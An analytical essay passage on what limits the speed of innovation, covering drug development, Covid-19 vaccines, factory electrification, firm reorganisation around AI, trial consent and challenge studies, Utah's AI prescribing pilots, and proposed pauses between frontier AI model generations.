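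Overlapping also wastes work when a project fails. Suppose a plant costs \$200 million and is useless for any other drug. At the success rates from Sertkaya and colleagues, a company that always starts building when Phase 3 begins would waste about \$145 million for every drug approved. Starting when Phase 2 begins would waste about \$760 million. If better predictions from AI raised the Phase 2 success rate from 36% to 74%, this waste would fall to about \$270 million.

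Starting approval work early has a similar drawback. In the example with 400 drugs a year, 86 enter Phase 3 and 57 reach the FDA. If reviewers started reading during Phase 3, they could have to review 51% more drugs for the same 50 approvals. This would shorten the wait for each approval, but it could also reduce the number of approvals per year if reviewers were already busy. AI that reads documents cheaply would lower the cost of the extra work.

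### How Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months

The FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Invention was already quick, with the first human trials under way by the end of March 2020. Making everything before those trials instantaneous would have saved less than a quarter of the eleven months.

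Most of the time saved came from the later stages. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the US vaccine programme and the companies changed the usual sequence:

| Work | What changed |
|---|---|
| Animal studies | Companies ran some of them at the same time as human trials |
| Trial phases | Companies combined phases or ran them concurrently |
| Manufacturing | Large-scale production began during the trials |
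| Early development | Some companies relied on data from other vaccines built with the same technology |
| Safety follow-up | The first authorisations came after about two months of monitoring |

Every company still collected safety and antibody data from a small number of people before it started a large trial. Participants then needed two doses, three or four weeks apart, followed by the two months of monitoring. This part of the critical path took almost three months, and neither more money nor a better vaccine design would have shortened it.

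The government took on much of the financial risk. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that the government had committed about \$13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least \$20 billion by mid-March 2021, though some of the money bought doses of vaccines that the FDA had already authorised. In January 2021, five of the six companies in the programme were manufacturing at commercial scale, but only two had an authorised vaccine. Manufacturing before authorisation would have been an expensive gamble for an ordinary drug, but the pandemic was reducing world output by roughly \$500 billion a month, so \$13 billion was less than one day's loss.

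Other conditions were unusual too. Scientists had already worked for years on vaccines against MERS, a related coronavirus, and the eleven months don't include that work. Lurie and colleagues explain, in an article reposted by Swasthya Khabar, that the first human trial of a new vaccine may be able to run alongside animal tests if people have already received other vaccines based on the same technology. Covid-19 was also spreading fast, which made it possible to measure protection within months, though *The Covid-19 Vaccine-Development Multiverse* (2020), an editorial, warned that a trial could measure efficacy only if its participants were in pandemic hot spots. Companies can't speed up trials of Alzheimer's drugs by choosing a location in this way, because there is nowhere that patients decline much faster.

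Once the vaccines had authorisation, manufacturing became the limiting stage. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Some supplies that used to ship within a week took 4 to 12 weeks to arrive. The programme had begun manufacturing while the vaccines were still being tested, but two months after authorisation it still didn't have enough doses.

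### Making the fast stage serve the slow one

The physicist Eliyahu Goldratt popularised a method for managing such bottlenecks, the theory of constraints, in his 1984 business novel *The Goal*. Managers find the step that limits output and make sure that it never stands idle or works on something useless. They run every other step at whatever pace most helps the limiting one. If that isn't enough, they pay for more capacity at that step, and then they look for the next constraint.

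The gain from speeding up one step depends on which step it is. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory worker who spent 319 seconds on each motor, including 163 on soldering cables. After a robot took over the soldering, that stage could handle 81% to 99% more motors. But making a whole motor takes 3,197 seconds, so the estimated gain for the factory was only about 5%. That estimate assumes the factory makes one motor at a time. If stations work on different motors at the same time, the slowest station limits output, so the robot could raise output by much more than 5% if it relieved that station, but otherwise would not raise it.

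In drug development, following Goldratt's method would mean using plentiful AI work to save scarce trial places, for instance by designing many candidates and testing only the best.

A research group can sometimes find a working drug sooner by taking longer over each attempt. Suppose the group can fund only one trial at a time, each trial takes six years, and one candidate in ten works. If it invents candidates instantly, it needs an average of ten trials, or 60 years, to find a drug that works. If it spends an extra year studying candidates before each trial, and this raises the success rate to one in five, it needs an average of five attempts of seven years each, or 35 years.

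Kazimi (2026) also suggests in *Evolving Drug Discovery* that choosing better molecules may matter more than finding them faster. Kazimi runs Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib. In one project, Nimbus took nine days to build a model that predicts how acidic a molecule is, and used it to fix a design problem linked to heart safety. Finding such a problem before a trial is much cheaper than finding it during one. But we can't tell from one company's examples how many trial failures this kind of work prevents.

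### Removing a stage or a check

Sometimes people can remove a stage or replace it with a quicker one. Lean replaces most of the work of checking a proof, and a surrogate endpoint can replace years of waiting for fractures. How much time this saves depends on the critical path. In the five-stage example, removing manufacturing saves a year if manufacturing comes after approval, but it saves only money if the company already builds its plant during testing.

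AI can also remove the checks between steps within a stage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of essential steps. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the output, but when AI does several consecutive steps, the person checks only the last output.

Suppose AI fetches some data, analyses them and drafts a report. It succeeds 95% of the time at fetching and drafting, but only 70% of the time at the analysis. Each check takes a person 30 minutes, and retrying after a failure takes no time beyond the next check. Considered alone, the analysis would need an average of 43 minutes of checking, so a person who can do it in 35 minutes would save time by doing it by hand. But that person would also have to check the data and the report separately, bringing the average total to 98 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the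 person checks only the report, the average total is about 47 minutes.

In this example, leaving the analysis to AI saves time even though a person is better at it. Considered alone, the analysis should go to AI only if the AI succeeds at least 86% of the time, but 34% is enough when the analysis is part of the chain. A company that decides step by step would miss this gain. The calculation also explains why returns can come in jumps. Better AI may make little difference until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then the company hands over several steps at once.

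Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the final output takes no longer when AI has done more of the steps. This may be too optimistic, because a report based on the wrong data can look good. In a toxicity study, finding the mistake later could cost far more than was saved by checking only the final output.

Some evidence suggests that companies already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined data on AI use with the order of steps in various jobs and business processes. AI was more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. When the steps that suit AI were scattered through a workflow, AI did fewer of them. A language model produced some of the orderings, but the results were similar for processes that practitioners had documented. The study measures where people use AI, not how much time they save.

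In drug development, many of the steps AI can do are scattered among laboratory steps. AI can design a molecule, but a laboratory then has to make and test it before AI can analyse the results. Automated laboratories could join these steps into longer chains, which may help more than making the AI steps faster.

### Why electric factories took decades

Factories went through a similar reorganisation when they switched from steam to electricity. For about three decades, US manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital) grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Over that decade, electricity's share of manufacturers' power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

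*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes how many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric equipment but kept the mechanical system that carried power to the machines. Some later used one motor for each group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so companies could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without shutting down the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that getting more output from the same equipment and labour mattered more than saving energy.

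Paul David attributes the delay to old factories that still worked, which were unprofitable to replace even if a new design might be better. Cheap electricity from central power stations also spread only after about 1914. Redesigned factories were not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. David and Wright argue that this changed how companies hired and organised workers, while a favourable investment climate helped them pay for new plants.

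AI could have helped engineers find better factory layouts sooner, perhaps by simulating thousands of them. But it would not have made an old building worth demolishing, and power companies would still have had to build power stations and lines. The same limits apply to a drug plant today. Work done on computers should be quicker to reorganise, because a company can try a new procedure without writing off a factory.

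OpenAI's staff show how fast people can reorganise their work around AI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, the company's tool for delegating work to AI agents. By June 2026, 14 months after its first release, Codex produced 99.8% of the output that OpenAI employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT. The share was 63% for business customers and 17% for individual users. Access alone doesn't explain the gap, and the study points to differences in skills, management and review procedures. OpenAI's employees also know AI unusually well and have no usage limits. The figures measure how much text and code the AI produced, not how much more productive anyone became.

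### Firms that redesigned their work

Giving people AI without changing their jobs may only save them some time. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, in which workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they did more tasks or different ones.

The best evidence that redesign helps comes from an experiment with 515 start-ups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received AI models, credits to use them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) found in *Mapping AI into Production* that the first group discovered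 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Compared with the other start-ups, they wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff.

Because both groups had the same tools, the difference probably comes from knowing where to use them. But the revenue gains were largest among the most successful start-ups, so a typical company may have gained much less than the average. One successful start-up went from no revenue to \$40,000 during the ten-week programme, which is impressive growth, but it is still a very small business. Start-ups also have few old procedures to replace. The experiment therefore supports the claim that good ideas for using AI are scarce more strongly than the claim that a hospital or a drug company could reorganise as easily.

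Reorganisation can also mean moving people to the tasks that machines can't do. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a product whose quality is calculated by multiplying together the quality of every task. One bad task can therefore ruin the product, as failed rubber seals destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Because a worker's time is fixed, when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others. Similarly, a laboratory can move its budget to human work when machines become cheap.

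Suppose someone divides ten hours equally among five tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the quality of the finished product is the five task qualities multiplied together. If a machine takes over one task and does it just as well, the person can spend 2.5 hours on each of the others instead of two. Each of those four tasks is then done 25% better, and the product's quality rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Real gains would usually be smaller, because extra hours tend to help less and less. The value of automating one task also depends on which others are automated, so a company may have to automate several together to benefit.

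People may not move to the remaining tasks on their own. A large Latin American bank introduced an app that automated routine transactions, and output per worker rose by about 20%. Sadun (2026), in *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm*, reports that employees kept concentrating on routine work. They moved to complex tasks, such as lending to small businesses, only after the bank redefined their roles and changed how it judged their performance. Long-serving employees adapted much more slowly. The app was not AI, but the same problem could arise if AI reduced doctors' paperwork and their hospital still rewarded them only for seeing patients, not for recruiting patients into trials.

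Reorganising can also lower productivity before raising it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used US census data from 2017 and 2021 to study manufacturers that adopted industrial AI. Productivity fell at first, and inventories of half-finished goods grew. Goods would build up this way if some steps sped up before others could keep pace, but early problems with new equipment could also be the cause. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI requires "systemic change", which causes friction, particularly in established firms. The data predate current AI systems, which may be easier to install, but employees still have to change how they work.

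The innovation pipeline is harder to reorganise than a single company because it runs through drug companies, hospitals, regulators and insurers, whose interests differ. If a regulator starts reviewing a drug during its trials, the company can sell it sooner, but the regulator does extra work on drugs that fail. During the pandemic, the US government took on much of the financial risk and coordinated the companies. For ordinary medicines, companies could cover the cost of early reviews through the fees they already pay the FDA. Hospitals would need a separate reason to change how they run trials, such as higher payments for starting sooner.

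## Must some stages stay human?

Even if AI could do the work in a stage of innovation, people may have to stay involved to provide evidence, give consent or make decisions legitimate. Researchers have to observe a new medicine in human bodies at some point. Only trial participants can agree to the risks they take. People bound by an official decision may be owed reasons, an appeal and an official who answers for it. Collecting the evidence can take years because bodies respond slowly. Consent and official decisions need much less time, and most of the delay around them is waiting, which organisations could shorten without removing the people.

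### Would a perfect predictor make trials unnecessary?

If an AI system could predict a new drug's effects on every patient without error, a trial would teach researchers nothing, and it would be wrong to expose anyone to its risks. The 1979 statement of principles behind American research ethics, reproduced in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, calls for reviewers to ask whether a study needs human subjects at all. The case for trials therefore gets weaker as predictions get better.

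But researchers would have to check how accurate the predictions are. To be 95% confident that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, they would need about 300 correct forecasts in a row. In the earlier example, 241 drugs enter Phase 2 each year, so they would need results from all the trials started over about 15 months, and each trial lasts more than two years. The companies that already simulate trials are nowhere near such a record. Even 300 correct forecasts might be little evidence that the system can predict results for a drug that works in a way none of the 300 did.

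Better prediction can make trials smaller and rarer, but someone still has to be the first to take a new drug. If regulators approved a drug on a forecast alone, its first patients would be the test subjects. Doctors would still have to watch them for side effects, but unlike trial participants, who know they are taking part in research, these patients might believe the drug was already proven. This could be a reasonable choice for a fatal disease with no treatment, as long as the patients understood that the drug hadn't been tested in people.

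### Who can give consent?

The Belmont commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. AI could help with the first two by explaining a trial in a patient's own language and answering questions at any hour. The commission suggested that researchers sometimes test whether people have understood the risks, and software could do this for every participant.

A drug company's AI system can't consent to a trial on a patient's behalf, because the purpose of consent is to let people choose what happens to them. Even if a model correctly predicts that 99 out of 100 patients would join, the company still has to ask all 100. A patient's own AI assistant could search for suitable trials and rule out bad ones, but a patient who let it sign them up for a trial they had never heard of would not have understood the risks.

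Some patients can't decide for themselves, for example because they are in a coma. The commission wanted researchers to seek permission from whoever is most likely to understand the patient's situation and act in their interest. An AI model of the patient's earlier views might help that person decide.

AI could also make consent worse. A recruitment chatbot that tried thousands of phrasings and kept those that got the most signatures might become very persuasive without helping anyone understand the trial. The commission conceded that nobody can say exactly where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

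The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of research ethics last revised in October 2024, requires a physician or another qualified person to seek each participant's consent. An ethics committee must also approve a study before it starts, and both requirements apply even during public health emergencies. The declaration is not itself a law, and a later version could let software seek consent, but it is much harder to see how it could drop the need for the participant's own agreement.

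### May volunteers accept more risk to save time?

In a challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers on purpose instead of waiting for participants to catch the disease, as they do in an ordinary vaccine trial. Rosenheck (2022) traces the method back at least to Edward Jenner's test of a smallpox vaccine in 1796 in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith argued in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* that challenge trials could replace Phase 3 trials of Covid-19 vaccines and save many months.

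The method is fast because so many participants become infected. In the first British study, 18 of 34 volunteers developed a sustained infection, according to *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*. At that rate, researchers would need about 100 volunteers to detect a vaccine that halves infections. In an ordinary trial, where only 1% of unvaccinated participants might catch the virus, researchers would need about 9,000.

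The possible benefits are very large compared with the risks. If each young, healthy volunteer had a one in 10,000 chance of dying, the chance of any death among 100 volunteers would be about 1%. Living kidney donors accept roughly the same individual risk to help one person. Covid-19 had killed more than 500,000 people by July 2020, so even a slightly earlier vaccine might have saved thousands.

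The Belmont principles leave room for this argument. The commission accepted that benefits to others alone can sometimes justify a risk, provided researchers protect participants' rights. When a study could cause serious impairment, the commission wanted committees to look to the likely benefit to the participant or, "in some rare cases, to the manifest voluntariness of the participation".

One objection to challenge trials is that volunteers consent to something researchers expect to harm them. *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials* notes that this makes them similar to Phase 1 trials, in which healthy people also take risks without expecting any medical benefit. If Phase 1 trials are acceptable, deliberate infection can't be wrong for that reason alone.

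It is harder to answer the objection that volunteers can't be properly informed about a new disease. Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, stress that researchers had to evaluate the risks while the facts were changing and disputed. A small trial of young adults also reveals little about older people or rare side effects. If 50 volunteers receive a vaccine and none has a serious reaction, researchers can rule out only reactions that affect more than about one person in 17, so they would still need a separate safety study of several thousand people.

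Evans (2020) argues in *Human Infection Challenge Studies* that a challenge trial is justified only if it might speed up a vaccine and there is some expectation that the vaccine will actually reach people sooner.

The British study came too late to speed up the first vaccines. The government's vaccine task force commissioned a consortium to build the capability for such studies in early 2020, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The first volunteers entered the study on 6 March 2021, 17 days after the government announced ethics approval but almost three months after the FDA had authorised the first vaccines. The study didn't test a vaccine, because researchers first had to establish how to infect people safely. Facilities and procedures that already exist could save time in another pandemic.

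*Pre-existing and early cellular immune factors correlate with functionally complete protection* reports that a specialist ethics committee approved the study and that volunteers gave written consent before both screening and enrolment. The volunteers were aged 18 to 30, and doctors excluded anyone with a known risk factor for severe disease. Volunteers stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days because their consent didn't cover the people they might infect.

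None of the volunteers became seriously unwell. But *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* found that the infected volunteers did slightly worse on memory and thinking tests than the uninfected ones over the following year, although none reported lasting problems. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence of harm. Still, nobody could have told the volunteers in advance how likely such an effect was.

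Challenge trials also become harder once many people are immune. In *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024) struggled to infect people who already had antibodies, even with much higher doses. The method therefore works best early in an outbreak, when doctors know least about the disease. Volunteers may reasonably accept that uncertainty to save time, but researchers should first show that the trial would make a vaccine available sooner.

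### Could a decision by software be legitimate?

A drug approval affects people who never agreed to it. A refusal stops the company from selling the drug and patients from buying it. The law therefore requires a fair procedure as well as an accurate decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare payments, and that an impartial person must decide and give reasons. US law also gives a company the opportunity for a hearing before the FDA refuses its drug application.

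Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that include suitable safeguards. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The article protects individuals, so it might cover a patient whom an AI system refused a prescription but would not cover a company whose drug application an AI system rejected.

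Having an official sign whatever the software recommends may not satisfy the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), worries that opaque algorithms will leave citizens unable to understand public decisions or take part in them. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that people need explanations of decisions made by software in order to defend their interests, for example by correcting a mistake or changing what they do next time.

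Neither argument requires a person to make every decision. Officials sometimes give reasons that hide their real motives, and they can take months to answer an appeal. An automated process might serve people better if it gave accurate reasons and independent auditors checked it. It could plausibly be legitimate if a legislature authorised it, a named official answered for its mistakes, and anyone affected could appeal to a person. If software decided 1,000 routine cases a year and 5% led to appeals, officials would handle 50 appeals a year.

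Since 2017, Germany's administrative procedure law has let authorities issue fully automated decisions where another law permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion or judgement. A simple tax assessment can qualify.

Drug approval usually can't be fully automated, because someone has to decide how much liver damage is acceptable for a given gain in lifespan. Reasonable people disagree about this even when they agree on the facts, so a more accurate model would not settle it. A government could set such trade-offs in advance and let software apply them, but unfamiliar drugs will raise some that nobody anticipated.

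### Utah's experiment with AI prescriptions

Utah is testing how little doctors need to be involved in routine decisions. A 2024 law lets the state suspend particular rules for an AI product during a limited, supervised period. In the state's first prescribing pilot, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the software's decisions in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000.

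A second pilot, which the company Nolla Health announced in October 2026, lets AI issue new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | Minimum length | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 4 weeks | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | 8 weeks | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
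| Later patients | None stated | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To reach the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Under the first stage's rules, 1,000 prescriptions take 2,000 reviews. In the third stage they take 100 reviews, plus reviews of the cases with escalations or side effects.

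These thresholds are sensible for a low-risk treatment, but meeting them would be weak evidence if the treatment were dangerous. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true risk could still be as high as one in 170.

Even in the first stage, the doctors need not make the process slow. The app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, and two doctors could check it the same day. Patients often wait far longer for a dermatologist's appointment than they spend in it. The app removes that wait, and people still make the final decision.

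The renewal pilot has relaxed doctors' oversight more slowly than its patient numbers might suggest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing the software's decisions after seven months. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It withheld renewal in the other 28%, and doctors considered 31% of its escalations overly cautious. Unnecessary escalations are safer than unsafe renewals, but they use up doctors' time. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state's independent review, now under way, will be more informative.

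The pilot also caused a dispute about who had the right to allow it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the partnership only after the system went live. Officials refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), replying that doctors were still approving every renewal, that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

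Consulting the board before the launch might have answered its complaint about being left out, which better software would not have done. Consultation would probably have taken weeks rather than years.

Utah has kept people accountable in other ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output. In another pilot, Legion's software for prescription renewals must transfer patients to a clinician on request, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Patients can therefore reach a clinician or sue the company even when no doctor has seen the prescription.

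### How long do the human steps take?

Consent adds very little to the length of a trial. Suppose each participant talks to a researcher for an hour and then has a week to decide. The Belmont commission warned that giving people too little time to consider can undermine consent, so some of this delay is worth keeping. But the participants' waiting periods can overlap. A trial that recruits 200 patients a month needs about 200 hours of conversation a month, little more than one full-time job spread across all its hospitals.

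Ethics review takes longer, mainly because of how committees organise it. If ten members each spend four hours reading an application and one hour discussing it, they could finish within a week. But if the committee meets once a month and wants documents two weeks in advance, the average application waits about a month for its meeting. If the members request changes and consider them at the next meeting, the review takes two months, almost nine tenths of which is waiting. These numbers are hypothetical, but the result is similar to legal limits in Europe, where the 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation gave countries 45 days to assess an application, plus extra time for questions.

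FDA staff spend about 7,850 hours reviewing a novel drug. Twenty people working on nothing else could do that in ten weeks, whereas a standard review usually takes 12 months from submission. Inspections, waiting for the company to answer questions, and the difficulty of dividing the work perfectly explain some of the difference, but much of it reflects queues and deadlines.

| Step | Time people need | Calendar time |
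|---|---|---|
| Consent, per participant | 1 week | 1 week |
| Ethics review, per trial | 1 week | 2 months |
| Standard FDA review | 10 weeks | 12 months |

With three trial phases, the time people need totals 16 weeks, or about 3% of the 117 months from preclinical work to approval. By Amdahl's law, drug development could be about 30 times as fast with all of these people still involved if everything else were instantaneous. The need for human decisions is therefore a weak argument that medicine must stay slow. The need to observe patients is a much stronger one, since the three trial phases take 70 months.

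Removing the waiting would save up to 15 months, making the whole sequence 1.15 times as fast. The actual saving would be smaller because companies often prepare for a trial while the ethics committee reviews it. Committees could achieve much of this saving by meeting weekly or discussing applications online.

The number of projects to review could become a bigger problem than the time each review takes. If AI led to ten times as many trials, committees would need ten times as many hours from their members, many of whom are volunteers, unless software did some of the reading. Human judgement would then take up a growing share of research costs, as Baumol's argument implies. Without more members, a project that needs only a week of review could wait in a very long queue.

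### Pauses that people add on purpose

Some delays are deliberate. Some researchers fear that AI that helps improve itself could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will start with 14 days and may increase the wait later.

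A fixed wait matters more as the rest of the work speeds up. The table shows how many new models a company could complete in a year if work on each model can start only once the previous one is available to help.

| Wait | If the work takes 6 months | If it takes 1 month | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 | No limit |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 8 | 26 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | 3 | 4 |

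At today's pace, a 14-day wait would make little difference. If AI made the work almost instantaneous, a 90-day wait would still limit the company to four models a year. This uses Amdahl's law as a safety measure by keeping a slow step that AI is not allowed to speed up. The real limit would be looser, because the company can keep using its older models during the wait.

Critics consider the 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that a self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that by only 12 weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the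 US lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks the two countries would probably have to coordinate.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The disagreement is mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe and whether rivals would also slow down. Amdahl's law can't settle either question, but it shows that 14 days would only weakly limit even very fast progress.

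How much a wait improves safety also depends on what people do during it. Two weeks may be enough to run prepared tests on a new model, but probably not to investigate an unexpected result. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve its safeguards, and will wait longer if they are still inadequate. AI could shorten that kind of delay by helping to build the safeguards, but it can't shorten a fixed 14-day wait.
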